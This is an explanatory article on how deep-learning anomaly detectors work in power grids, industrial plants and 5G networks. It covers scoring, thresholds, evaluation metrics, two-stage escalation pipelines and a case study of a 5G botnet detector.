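# How reliable are deep-learning anomaly detectors in power grids, industrial plants and 5G networks?

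## What does a learned anomaly detector do in a grid, a plant or a 5G network?

An anomaly detector is a program that scores how far each observation departs from normal behaviour and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A learned detector uses data to learn what normal behaviour or known attacks look like, whereas older systems rely on rules written by engineers. Deep-learning detectors do this with a many-layered neural network. Vendors and researchers offer them to operators of power grids, industrial plants and 5G mobile networks, who want early warning of equipment faults and intrusions.

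### What there is to watch

Grids and plants run on control loops. A sensor measures a physical quantity such as pressure or voltage and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a target and computes a correction, which an actuator (such as a valve, motor or circuit breaker) carries out. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, one cycle of such a loop takes anywhere from milliseconds to minutes. When the equipment is spread across a region, as in a power grid or a pipeline, a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system gathers readings at a control centre and sends commands back.

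A detector can monitor the measurements, the commands, or the network messages that carry both. The messages are worth monitoring because many industrial protocols have no authentication, so a device that receives a well-formed command to open a breaker cannot check who sent it. The equipment also stays in service for 10 to 15 years or longer, often without spare memory or computing power for added security, which is a good reason to run the detector on a separate machine that reads traffic but sends none.

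A 5G network has two main parts. The radio access network consists of the base stations, which manage the radio spectrum and connect phones and other devices over the air. The core network authenticates subscribers, keeps track of where they are and connects them to the internet. *Chapter 3* of an online textbook on 5G mobile networks suggests a working model of one core per metropolitan area, with dozens or hundreds of cell towers attached.

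Much of the data that a security detector examines in a 5G network consists of flow records, each summarising the packets that two endpoints exchange in one connection. The radio side adds measurements such as radio quality, throughput, latency and resource usage (*KPI-Aware Multimodal Anomaly Detection for 5G and Open RAN Telemetry*, 2026). Detectors often use these measurements to find faults rather than attacks. For example, *Machine Learning-Driven Anomaly Detection for 5G O-RAN Performance Metrics* (Azkaei, Joshi and Exarchakos, 2025) uses signal quality and the share of radio capacity in use to spot devices whose connection is about to slow down badly.

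### Signatures, labelled attacks and normal-only training

Many intrusion detection systems in use do not learn from data. A signature-based system holds a list of patterns from known attacks and raises an alarm when traffic matches one. A standard example is Snort, which Martin Roesch developed in 1998 and Cisco now maintains. Feng and Sakurai's survey *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) concluded that signature systems remain the mainstream, while neural networks have seen very limited practical use after more than two decades of research. Signatures give few false alarms on known threats, and an analyst can read the rule that triggered an alarm. However, they miss attacks not yet described, and an attacker can sometimes evade them by encoding the same payload differently.

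An anomaly detector starts from a baseline of ordinary activity instead. NIST's examples of detectable events include unusually large data transfers, new connections between devices and logins outside working hours. None of these is an attack in itself, so flagging them can cause false alarms. *AI/ML for 5G and Beyond Cybersecurity* (2025), a review, reports that learned detectors can find previously unseen attacks, but have a higher false-alarm rate than signatures and produce alarms that are harder to explain.

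A supervised classifier trains on examples labelled as normal or as a particular attack, while a normal-only model trains only on ordinary operation. According to *AI/ML for 5G and Beyond Cybersecurity*, supervised methods tend to perform better, but the labels are expensive. Feng and Sakurai add that even experts struggle to tell an attack from traffic that is odd but harmless. Normal-only training avoids the labelling work, but *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) points out that it leads to alarms on rare, benign behaviour. A maintenance shutdown would be a typical case.

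The terminology is confusing because many papers on "anomaly detection" train on labelled attacks. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), a systematic review, counts supervised training as a form of anomaly detection and calls training only on normal data "semi-supervised". *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* calls the modelling of normal behaviour "unsupervised". Feng and Sakurai describe one 2019 network, which is a classifier, as a "multi-class classification anomaly" detector. A reader has to look at the training data, not the title, to know what a result means. A classifier's success on the kinds of attack it trained on is weak evidence that it will detect new kinds, which are the usual reason for wanting an anomaly detector.

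### From readings to a score

In an invented example, a pump has three sensors, for motor speed, flow and outlet pressure, each scaled from 0 to 1. In normal running, the three readings rise and fall together. At noon they are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.58. A minute later they are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.70. The motor is turning at the same speed, but little water is getting through and pressure has built up. If each of these values also occurs separately on ordinary days, a fixed limit on any one sensor would raise no alarm.

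An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. Training on normal data adjusts the network until the rebuilt values lie close to the originals. To squeeze three readings into one number, it has to exploit the fact that they move together. In the simplest case it keeps their average and outputs that average three times. The score is the reconstruction error, often the mean of the squared differences:

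$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

where $x_i$ is a reading, $\hat{x}_i$ its rebuilt value and $N$ the number of readings. The noon readings average 0.60, so the differences are 0, 0.02 and −0.02 and the score is about 0.0003. The later readings average 0.50, the differences are 0.10, −0.30 and 0.20, and the score is 0.047, about 175 times higher. Nothing in the network represents a blocked valve. The score rises because the readings break the one regularity that the network learned.

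A forecaster predicts the next reading from the preceding ones and uses the prediction error as its anomaly score. If the flow readings are 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62, a forecaster that continues the trend predicts 0.64. If the sensor then reports 0.20, the error is 0.44, or 0.19 when squared. The LSTM (long short-term memory), which carries information from one time step to the next, is a common network for forecasting. Forecasters are weak at detecting slow change. If the flow drops by 0.01 every minute, each prediction starts from the already lowered value, so the error stays small.

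The order of messages helps reveal some attacks, whichever error is used as the score. In a replay attack, the intruder records genuine messages and sends them again, so each message looks normal on its own. In a masquerade attack, the intruder poses as a legitimate device. *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026) studied both attacks on the messages that devices in an electrical substation exchange. Models that read the messages in order detected these attacks most clearly, because the counters inside the messages were out of sequence.

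A classifier needs labelled examples of each event that it should recognise. It computes a raw output $z_k$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For the pump, raw outputs of 0 for "normal", 3 for "blocked valve" and 0.5 for "forged reading" become probabilities of about 4%, 88% and 7%. One minus the probability of "normal", here 0.96, can serve as the anomaly score. Unlike a reconstruction or prediction error, this score comes with a label for the problem, here "blocked valve". But the probabilities cover only the classes in the training data, so any other kind of event still gets one of the existing labels, possibly "normal".

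### From a score to an alarm

With a threshold of 0.002, the autoencoder's noon score of 0.0003 passes and the later score of 0.047 sets off an alarm. No single threshold is correct, but for a model trained only on normal data, designers usually base it on the model's scores on a validation set, which is normal data kept out of training. *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025), which deals with nuclear reactor signals, sets the threshold from the distribution of the validation errors.

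*Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) sets the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the validation errors. If later operation resembles the validation data, about one normal reading in twenty will set off a false alarm. The process makes several product grades with different noise levels, so each grade has its own model and threshold. A single threshold would cause false alarms on the noisy grades or miss faults on the quiet ones.

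For robotic assembly, *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (2025) sets the alarm threshold for each sensor signal at the largest error in any normal run. None of those runs can then trigger an alarm, but a single freak reading among them is enough to raise the threshold. Adding a tolerance to the threshold reduces false alarms further but, according to the paper, may make the detector less sensitive to real failures.

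### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 flows, of which 100 belong to attacks. A confusion matrix sorts the outcomes:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Normal | 99 (false positives) | 9,801 (true negatives) | 9,900 |

Recall, also called the detection rate or true-positive rate, is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of normal items that it flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, here 80 of 179, or 45%. More than half of the alarms are false, even with a false-positive rate of 1%, because normal flows outnumber attacks by 99 to 1.

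The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, which here comes to 0.57. It is closer to the lower of the two but doesn't show which one is lower. Liao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *RANGAN*, report an F1 score of up to 83% for detecting contention in a 5G radio access network. A detector with 83% precision and 83% recall would get that score, and so would one with perfect precision and 71% recall. An operator using the second detector would get no false alarms but would miss more of the contention.

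Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is the most misleading of the common measures. The detector in the table classifies 9,881 of 10,000 flows correctly, an accuracy of 98.8%. A program that never raises an alarm would score 99%, because it would be right about all 9,900 normal flows, even though it would miss all 100 attacks and have a recall of zero. Google uses the same 1% case in its training material for developers and advises against using accuracy for imbalanced data. In the substation data of *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks*, about 93% of the traffic is normal, so a program that never raises an alarm would be roughly 93% accurate.

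All these figures are for one threshold. At a lower threshold, the same detector might catch 95 attacks but raise 495 false alarms, a precision of 16%, while at a higher one it might catch 50 with only 10 false alarms, a precision of 83%. *From Patterns to Threats* (2026) found this trade-off with an autoencoder for industrial systems, where overly cautious thresholds gave very high precision but reduced recall.

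Google describes the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve as a plot of recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen normal item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both autoencoder-based models in *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* exceeded 0.87, which shows that reconstruction error helps distinguish attacks from normal traffic. An operator can't work out how many alarms to expect from this figure alone, because that depends on the threshold and on how rare attacks are.

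The substation study set its alarm threshold with the Youden index, which picks the point where recall minus the false-positive rate is greatest. This calculation needs known attacks in the validation data, so a detector trained without attack labels may still need them to set its threshold. An operator who has no recorded attacks cannot repeat the procedure. The paper recommends recalibrating on local normal traffic before deployment.

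### Faults, attacks and the price of an error

A fault is an unintended failure, such as a worn bearing or a bad software update, while an attack is deliberate. A score that measures departure from normal cannot distinguish them, since a low flow reading at a pump could come from a blocked valve or a forged sensor message. In August 2006, staff at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in the United States had to shut down a reactor by hand after controllers stopped responding and two water pumps failed. Later tests showed that excessive network traffic had crashed the controllers. NIST lists the event as non-malicious, though a denial-of-service attack also produces a flood of traffic. Somebody has to work out whether an anomaly is a fault or an attack, because a maintenance crew and a security team will respond differently.

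In a power grid, a missed attack can lead to a blackout. On 23 December 2015, intruders remotely operated breakers at more than 50 regional substations in Ukraine, causing outages that affected over 225,000 customers. A false alarm takes up an engineer's time if the detector only sends alerts, but it may cause an outage if the detector can open breakers itself.

Missed anomalies and false alarms have both caused harm in industrial systems, with or without learned detectors. In June 1999, a pipeline at Bellingham, Washington, leaked 237,000 gallons of gasoline, which ignited and killed three people. The SCADA system was performing so poorly that the controllers could not see the abnormal operation develop. In 2008, a false alarm triggered a 48-hour emergency shutdown at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. A software update on one computer had reset data on the control system, and the safety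 systems treated the missing data as a drop in cooling water. Checking an alarm can also do damage. When staff at a chip factory probed its control network to list the connected devices, a production system hung and $50,000 worth of wafers was lost.

A missed fault in a mobile network first means poor service for subscribers, but other services depend on the same links. In 1997, a teenager disabled part of the telephone network in Worcester, Massachusetts, and cut off phone service to an airport's control tower and fire department. A single false alarm does less harm. Azkaei and colleagues designed their detector to move a device to another cell before its connection degrades, so a false alarm causes an unnecessary handover. Their companion algorithm rules out neighbouring cells with anomalous signal strength or interference, on average 41% of the candidates. If it wrongly rejects a good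 cell, the device may have to use a worse one.

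## Why is detection split into a fast stage and a slow stage?

A detector on a busy network has little time for each item because new traffic arrives while it is still computing. A link running at 10 gigabits per second can carry 1.25 million packets of 1,000 bytes every second, which leaves 0.8 microseconds per packet if the detector examines them one by one. Summarising packets as flows makes the task easier, but the time limit is still tight. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) counts a detector as viable if it spends less than 100 microseconds on a flow, or examines more than 10,000 flows per second on one processor core.

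Neural networks can exceed this budget many times over. Liu, Shaowang and colleagues (2024), in *ServeFlow*, timed several models that identify the application behind a flow, a task that requires similar computation to attack detection. A decision tree, which sorts an item by a series of simple tests, took about 0.05 milliseconds using only the first packet. A convolutional neural network using the first ten packets took 7.3 milliseconds, or 141 times as long. At 10,000 flows per second, the tree would use about half of one processor core, while the network would need more than 70 cores.

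The slower model also has to wait for its ten packets. The median wait for just the second packet was tens of milliseconds, and the longest waits ran from a second to more than a quarter of an hour. Adding computers does not shorten this wait. But the extra packets improve detection, raising the tree's F1 score from 0.845 with one packet to 0.909 with ten. An operator who wants to block an attack while it is happening therefore has to choose between detecting it early and detecting it more accurately.

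A layered pipeline runs a fast stage on every flow and passes some flows to a slower, more accurate stage, a step known as escalation. This saves a lot of computation if most flows are easy to classify. But slower models are not always more accurate. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a model built from many decision trees beat the neural network on ten packets, with an F1 score of 0.973 against 0.930, and ran about 20 times faster. Before building a pipeline, a designer should check that the slow stage improves accuracy enough to justify the extra computation.

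The two stages can also run in different places. Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *CITADEL*, built a detector for radio jamming in factories. Its fast stage has only 1,362 adjustable parameters and fits on the microcontroller inside a wireless sensor, while its slow stage has millions and runs on a graphics processor in the control room. Uddin, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Hierarchical Intrusion Detection System for Internet of Vehicles*, divide the work between roadside computers and the cloud because the roadside equipment also lacks the power to run a large model.

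### Suspicious items or doubtful items

Designers use two different rules for what to escalate. Under escalation on suspicion, the fast stage passes on whatever looks like an attack and records the rest as normal. Under escalation on uncertainty, it passes on only the items that it cannot classify with confidence. Suppose that the fast stage computes a probability of attack for each flow. A suspicion rule might escalate everything above 0.10, and an uncertainty rule everything between 0.10 and 0.90:

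| Probability of attack | Escalation on suspicion | Escalation on uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Record as normal | Record as normal |
| 0.45 | Send to slow stage | Send to slow stage |
| 0.97 | Send to slow stage | Raise an alarm at once |

The rules differ only in how they treat a flow that is almost certainly an attack. Under a suspicion rule, the slow stage checks the flow, which helps remove false alarms. An uncertainty rule skips this check, which saves time but risks leaving a confident false alarm uncorrected.

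CITADEL escalates inputs that look suspicious. *VPID* (Chen, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a detector for small companies that does the same. A decision tree scores each session on features such as packet counts and request lengths, and only sessions above a threshold go to a second model that analyses their text. ServeFlow instead escalates a flow when its classification is too uncertain, measured as 1 minus the probability of the most likely class.

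### Face detection and the reject option

Escalation on suspicion became well known through face detection. A typical image contains about 50,000 combinations of position and size at which a face might appear, and nearly all of them contain no face. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, arranged 38 classifiers in a sequence they called a cascade. The first needed only about 60 processor instructions. They set its threshold so low that it found every face in their validation data, but it also wrongly passed 40% of the candidates without a face. A rejection at any stage was final, so only a candidate that passed all 38 counted as a face.

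Viola and Jones report in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade* that their face detector rejected most candidates early, and that an average candidate went through fewer than two stages. They credit the idea of a fast filter to an earlier face detector by Rowley and colleagues, which used a quick neural network to find candidates for a slower one. Intrusion detection is similar in that real attacks, like faces, are rare among the items examined.

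Escalating uncertain cases comes from the reject option, which lets a classifier give no answer. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow derived the best rule for when to reject. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and $c$ for a rejection. If the most likely class has probability $p$, answering has an expected penalty of $1-p$, so the classifier should reject when $p < 1-c$. With $c = 0.2$, the example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the classifier answers only when one class has a probability above 80%.

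In this form, the rule treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. Few operators would agree. Santillana (2026), in *VX-One*, a recent study of layered intrusion detection, gives the standard correction for a detector that must choose between alarm and no alarm. It should raise an alarm when the probability of attack exceeds

$$\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

where $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed attack. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold falls from 0.5 to about 0.09.

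### The arithmetic of escalation on suspicion

Under escalation on suspicion, an attack causes an alarm only if both stages flag it. Let $r_1$ be the fast stage's recall and $r_2$ the slow stage's recall on the attacks that it receives. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the matching false-positive rates. The rates for the whole pipeline are then

$$r = r_1 r_2, \qquad f = f_1 f_2$$

*Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004) gives the same formulas for any number of stages. Ten stages, each with 99% recall and a 30% false-positive rate, have an overall recall of about 90% and an overall false-positive rate of about 6 in a million. Weak filters can therefore combine into a very selective detector, but every added stage also rejects some real cases.

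Since $r_2$ cannot exceed 1, overall recall cannot exceed $r_1$. If the fast stage discards 5% of attacks, even a perfect slow stage leaves recall at 95%, because it never receives the discarded ones. CITADEL's fast stage came close to avoiding this loss. It escalated all jamming of the types used in training, and all jamming in 14 of 15 new scenarios. In the remaining scenario, which combined short bursts with a triangular waveform, the fast stage dropped 2.5% of the recordings and the slow stage wrongly cleared another 2.5%.

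A lower threshold in the fast stage raises the ceiling but sends more traffic to the slow stage. If the stages take $c_1$ and $c_2$ milliseconds per item and the fast stage escalates a share $q$ of all items, the mean cost is

$$\bar{c} = c_1 + q\,c_2, \qquad q = b\,r_1 + (1-b)\,f_1$$

where $b$ is the base rate, the share of items that really are attacks. When attacks are rare, $q$ is almost equal to $f_1$, so the fast stage's false alarms determine nearly all of the slow stage's workload.

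In an invented example, 100 of 1,000,000 flows are malicious. The fast stage has a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.02. The slow stage has a recall of 0.98 and a false-positive rate of 0.01 on the flows it receives.

| | Malicious flows | Normal flows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the fast stage | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Escalated to the slow stage | 95 | 19,998 | 20,093 |
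| Causing an alarm | 93 | 200 | 293 |

The pipeline finds 93 of the 100 attacks. The fast stage misses five and the slow stage misses another two. The slow stage also removes 99% of the false alarms, so about 32% of alarms are real, compared with 0.5% if the fast stage raised them directly.

With a fast stage that takes 0.05 milliseconds per flow and a slow stage that takes 7 milliseconds on the 2.01% of flows that reach it, the mean time is 0.05 + 0.0201 × 7, or about 0.19 milliseconds per flow. Running the slow stage on every flow would take 7 milliseconds per flow, about 37 times as long. For the million flows, computing time would rise from about three minutes to almost two hours.

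The pipeline reaches a verdict quickly on normal traffic, so its average latency (the time from an event to the verdict) understates the delay for the attacks it detects. Every attack that causes an alarm has gone through both stages, which takes 7.05 milliseconds plus any time spent in a queue. This is slightly longer than if the slow stage had examined the attack directly. If the fast stage instead escalates only the events it is uncertain about, an obvious attack can cause an alarm after 0.05 milliseconds.

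### When both stages make the same mistakes

The formulas hold only if $r_2$ and $f_2$ describe the slow stage's performance on escalated items, which a separate test on ordinary traffic does not measure. The normal flows that reach the slow stage are those the fast stage flagged as possible attacks, and the slow stage may misclassify them too.

If the slow stage in the invented example had a false-positive rate of 0.5 on the escalated flows instead of 0.01, the pipeline would still find 93 attacks with the same amount of computation. But it would raise 9,999 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

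A slow stage with a good test result can still have a false-positive rate of 0.5 on the flows escalated to it. Suppose that in a test on all the normal traffic, it wrongly flags just 1% of flows, or 9,999 of 999,900. If the fast stage also flags all 9,999, they make up half of the 19,998 normal flows it escalates, and it removes none of the slow stage's false alarms. Multiplying the two separately measured rates, 0.02 and 0.01, would give an estimate of 200 false alarms, too low by a factor of 50.

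Recall, by contrast, is higher when the two stages miss the same attacks. Suppose the fast stage misses five of 100 attacks and the slow stage, tested alone, misses two. If those two are among the five, the pipeline finds 95 attacks. If the stages have no misses in common, it finds 93. The best slow stage to pair with a given fast stage is therefore one that misses the same attacks but raises false alarms on different normal traffic.

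In real systems, escalated items are harder to classify. Viola and Jones trained each stage of their cascade on the mistakes of earlier stages, and found that later stages had higher false-positive rates at the same recall. In CITADEL, most unnecessary escalations happened because people moving around the room disturbed the radio signal much as weak jamming does. One part of the slow stage, trained on all kinds of normal recordings, raised too many false alarms on these unusual recordings until Bouferroum and colleagues retrained it on normal recordings that the fast stage had escalated.

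After retraining, 8.6% of normal recordings reached the slow stage, and 0.4% of all normal recordings caused an alarm. The slow stage therefore raised false alarms on nearly 5% of the normal recordings it received, over ten times the overall rate. When Bouferroum and colleagues sent every recording directly to the slow stage, detection of new jamming types changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the fast stage had saved computing without noticeably affecting how well the detector found attacks. All the recordings came from one laboratory, where the mix of movement and interference may be simpler than on a factory floor.

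### The arithmetic of escalation on uncertainty

Under escalation on uncertainty, each item gets its final verdict from exactly one stage. Overall accuracy is therefore a weighted average:

$$A = (1-q)\,a_1 + q\,a_2$$

Here $a_1$ is the fast stage's accuracy on the items it keeps, and $a_2$ is the slow stage's accuracy on the items escalated to it. The mean cost is again $c_1 + q\,c_2$.

In another invented example, a fast stage classifies 90% of all items correctly. It keeps the 80% it is most confident about and gets 97% of those right. It would get only 62% of the other 20% right, so it passes them to the slow stage. If the slow stage gets 85% of these harder items right, overall accuracy rises to 94.6%, but if it gets only 60% right, accuracy falls to 89.6%, slightly worse than without a slow stage.

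Liu and colleagues found that escalating every case to the slower model did not give the best results, because it sometimes replaced a correct verdict from the fast stage with a wrong one.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best possible escalation rule. The pipeline should escalate an item when the slow stage is more likely to be right than the fast stage, by a margin large enough to justify running it. The fast stage's confidence estimates only its own chance of being right. That is enough if the slow stage is equally reliable on every item, but it can mislead if the slow stage is reliable only on certain kinds of items. For example, a model that reads message text, like the second stage of VPID, has no text to read in an encrypted session, so escalating the session doesn't help even when the fast stage is unsure.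 Escalation also doesn't help on items with unreliable labels, where neither stage can do better than chance.

An operator also needs the same calculation for attacks alone. Out of 100 attacks, a fast stage might confidently flag 60, escalate 30 and confidently pass 10 as normal. If the slow stage catches 27 of the 30, recall is 87%. Even a perfect slow stage could only raise recall to 90%, because it never receives the attacks that the fast stage confidently passes as normal.

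Confident mistakes are a particular danger with new attacks. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity, where an item could belong to more than one class, from novelty, where the training data contained little like it. A classifier's probabilities reveal ambiguity better than novelty. In CITADEL, a score based only on the classifier's confidence detected 8.4% of new jamming, while the full slow stage, which also measured how far a recording lay from the training data, detected 97.1%. This result covers one classifier and one kind of attack, but it is a strong reason not to rely on low confidence alone to escalate unfamiliar attacks.

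A model's confidence can also become unreliable when traffic changes. Santillana tested several models on CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset with five days of simulated office traffic and attacks. When the test data came from different days than the training data, the typical gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy grew from about 4 to 40 percentage points. A confidence threshold chosen beforehand would then send the wrong items to the slow stage.

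### When the slow stage is overloaded

Designers often size the slow stage for the usual share of escalated traffic. If $\lambda$ items arrive per second, a fraction $q$ of them is escalated, and each escalated item takes $c_2$ seconds, one slow worker can keep up only while $\lambda q c_2$ is below 1. A worker that takes 7 milliseconds per flow can handle about 143 flows per second. If 5,000 flows arrive per second and 2% are escalated, it receives 100 per second and keeps up.

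If the escalated share jumps to 10% while the arrival rate stays the same, the slow stage receives 500 flows per second and its backlog grows by 357 every second. After one minute, more than 21,000 flows are waiting, and a newly escalated flow waits two and a half minutes for its verdict. The fast stage still runs at a quarter of its capacity, so testing it alone would not reveal the problem.

A software update may raise the escalated share by making harmless traffic look unusual. A flood of malicious traffic will also raise it if the fast stage works as intended. In CITADEL, the fast stage discards about 92% of normal recordings but escalates all recordings of known jamming, so most of the reduction in the slow stage's work disappears during an attack. An attacker may also cause a surge on purpose to keep the slow stage busy.

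The operator then has three basic options:

- **Queue the items.** Every item eventually gets a verdict, but perhaps too late to block an attack, and the queue may run out of memory.
- **Drop some items.** Latency stays low, but any attack among the dropped items goes undetected.
- **Use the fast verdict.** Under escalation on uncertainty, this means accepting the fast stage's best guess on the hardest items. Under escalation on suspicion, it means raising an alarm for every flagged item, which in the million-flow example would produce about 20,000 false alarms instead of 200.

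If the fast stage escalates only suspicious cases, raising the escalation threshold during a surge reduces the load on the slow stage but also lowers the system's maximum recall, at a time when attacks may be more common than usual.

Liu and colleagues observed both queueing and dropping when they increased the traffic. With one worker, ServeFlow kept up until about 4,300 new flows arrived per second, after which its queue and latency grew. Three systems without a queue kept their latency steady but gave no verdict on some flows. The published F1 scores in this comparison cover only the flows that received a verdict, so a system could drop much of its traffic without lowering its score. An operator comparing products needs to know the share of traffic that goes unexamined at peak load as well as the accuracy.

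## What did the two-level detector designed for 5G give up for speed?

While 5G was still in development, Fernández Maimó, Perales Gómez and colleagues (2018), in *A Self-Adaptive Deep Learning-Based System for Anomaly Detection in 5G Networks*, designed a layered pipeline to find botnets, groups of infected devices that an attacker controls remotely. They expected 5G traffic to be too fast for any tool that reads packet contents. Snort, one such tool, starts to drop packets at about 1.5 gigabits per second and lost 20% of them at 10 gigabits per second in one test they cite. Their detector instead reads flow records, which are far smaller and remain usable when traffic is encrypted.

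The researchers write that the fast stage has to answer quickly, "even at the expense of sacrificing accuracy", because a second stage will refine its results. It is hard to establish how much accuracy is lost, because some of the measured errors have little to do with speed and the researchers never tested the second stage.

### From flow record to alarm

A collector at the edge of the network, near the base stations, gathers flow records. After each new flow, it computes 288 statistics on the traffic of the past 30 and 60 seconds. Some cover all flows in those periods, and others cover only the flows that share an address with the newest one. This context matters because one short connection to a mail server is ordinary, but 200 from the same phone within a minute may be spam.

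A small deep belief network then classifies this list of statistics, called a feature vector, as normal or anomalous. Each layer of such a network first learns to represent its input without labels, and training on labelled examples then adjusts all the layers together. The best-scoring version has layers of 16 and 4 units, a single output and about 4,700 adjustable parameters. It was trained on labelled botnet traffic, so it is a classifier rather than a model of normal behaviour.

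When a vector looks anomalous, the fast stage sends it to the core network with a time stamp, in a message the designers call a symptom. This is escalation on suspicion, but the slow stage is unusual. An LSTM is supposed to judge the sequence of symptoms from all parts of the network rather than examine each item again, so it could in principle recognise an attack spread over many base stations.

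The aggregate features show that something is wrong in an area but not which device is responsible. When the core reports a botnet, the system therefore starts a packet inspection tool such as Snort at the affected base stations, and moves it if the suspect devices move. Snort relies on signatures of known attacks, so this step may fail for new botnets.

### Accuracy on known and unseen botnets

Fernández Maimó and colleagues had no suitable 5G data, so they used CTU-13. According to Stratosphere Lab's *The CTU-13 Dataset*, researchers at the Czech Technical University made its 13 captures of network traffic in 2011, deliberately running botnet malware in each. *CTU 13*, an entry in the German research institute FKIE's dataset catalogue, lists seven botnet families and describes the infected machines as virtual computers running Windows XP. The malware and background traffic are real, but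 they come from a campus network rather than from phones.

The labels are also imperfect. The dataset's creators first marked every flow as background, then relabelled the flows of machines they knew to be clean or infected. If another campus computer had an unnoticed infection, a correct alarm about it would count as false. Stratosphere Lab still describes CTU-13 as the field's reference botnet dataset.

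On botnets that also appeared in the training data, the fast stage had a precision of 0.8126 and a recall of 0.9934. The researchers also tested it on a harder split, proposed in *An empirical comparison of botnet detection methods* (García, Grill and colleagues, 2014), in which no botnet family appears in both the training and test data. Precision fell to 0.6863 and recall to 0.7095, so this stage missed about three in ten anomalous vectors, and about three in ten of its alarms were false.

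The first pair of scores may be too high. Consecutive vectors describe almost the same minute of traffic, so if vectors from one capture were split at random between training and testing, the test set would contain near-copies of the training examples.

Other results for known CTU-13 botnets vary too much to be a good guide. In *Botnet Detection on CTU-13 Using Lightweight Machine Learning Models*, Gurappa, Iyengar and colleagues (2026) classified single flows with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Its F1 score was 0.46 at the default threshold, compared with 0.89 for the 5G design. This fits the idea that a single flow contains too little information, but *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) reports an F1 score of 0.98 on the same dataset. The studies prepared and divided the data differently, so their scores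 can't be used to rank the detectors.

A follow-up, *Dynamic management of a deep learning-based anomaly detection system for 5G networks* (Fernández Maimó, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2026), compared networks of three sizes, which gives a better indication of what was lost by using a small one. The paper first appeared online in May 2018, and the 2026 date is that of a reposting.

| Units in each hidden layer | Known botnets: precision | Known botnets: recall | Unseen botnets: precision | Unseen botnets: recall |
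|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 8, 4 | 83.1% | 99.5% | 68.6% | 71.0% |
| 128, 64, 32 | 95.4% | 99.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% |
| 128, 128, 64, 64, 32, 32 | 95.3% | 99.0% | 86.9% | 48.0% |

The smallest network gave up precision on known botnets, where the middle network removed most of the smallest network's false alarms without missing more attacks. On unseen botnets, the larger networks had lower recall, so these results don't suggest that a slower, larger network would have found more of the new botnets. The largest raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than half of the anomalous vectors. A different threshold might have changed that balance, but each network has only one published pair of scores.

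### What the speed figures cover

Fernández Maimó and colleagues ran their speed tests on one Nvidia GeForce GTX 1080, a consumer graphics card of the time. Their fastest program classified 12 million vectors per second when each vector had 64 features, 7.9 million with 128 features, 4.5 million with 256 and 2.48 million with 512.

Fernández Maimó and colleagues timed a different network from the one they had scored for accuracy in the 2018 paper. The timed network had six hidden layers and, with 256 features, needs about 14 times as many multiplications as the small one they had scored. The small network should therefore run at least as fast, which makes the speed estimate cautious. But it may be only slightly faster, because networks with one, three and six hidden layers ran at similar speeds on the card. The researchers concluded that much of the time was spent moving data to the card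 rather than computing.

This weakens the case for giving up any accuracy. On a graphics card, an operator could have used the middle network, with its 95% precision on known botnets, while losing little speed. Network size affects speed more on an ordinary processor, where the best rate fell from 1.3 million vectors per second with one hidden layer to 0.8 million with six.

The follow-up reports both speed and accuracy for the six-layer network, though the speed test used 256 features and the accuracy test used 288. The network could classify more than 4 million vectors per second, but its recall on unseen botnets was 48%. Quoting that speed alongside the small network's 71% recall would combine the best results of two different detectors.

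More seriously, the speed measurements excluded the time needed to prepare the vectors. In the 2018 paper's example, a city has 50 base stations and a million phones, each producing 10 flows per second. Each base station then handles 200,000 flows per second, and a 60-second window covers 12 million. The collector has to update its statistics after every new flow. Neither paper reports how long these updates take, and they could be slower than the neural network.

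### Adding capacity by rule

The imagined city produces 10 million flows per second in total, more than one card could classify. The follow-up therefore adds policies, which are rules that trigger an action when the network meets a condition. One kind changes a virtual machine's resources, for example by adding memory when usage passes a limit. Another replaces the detection model when a better one is available. The third starts and stops programs, including Snort and a version of the detector that runs on a graphics card.

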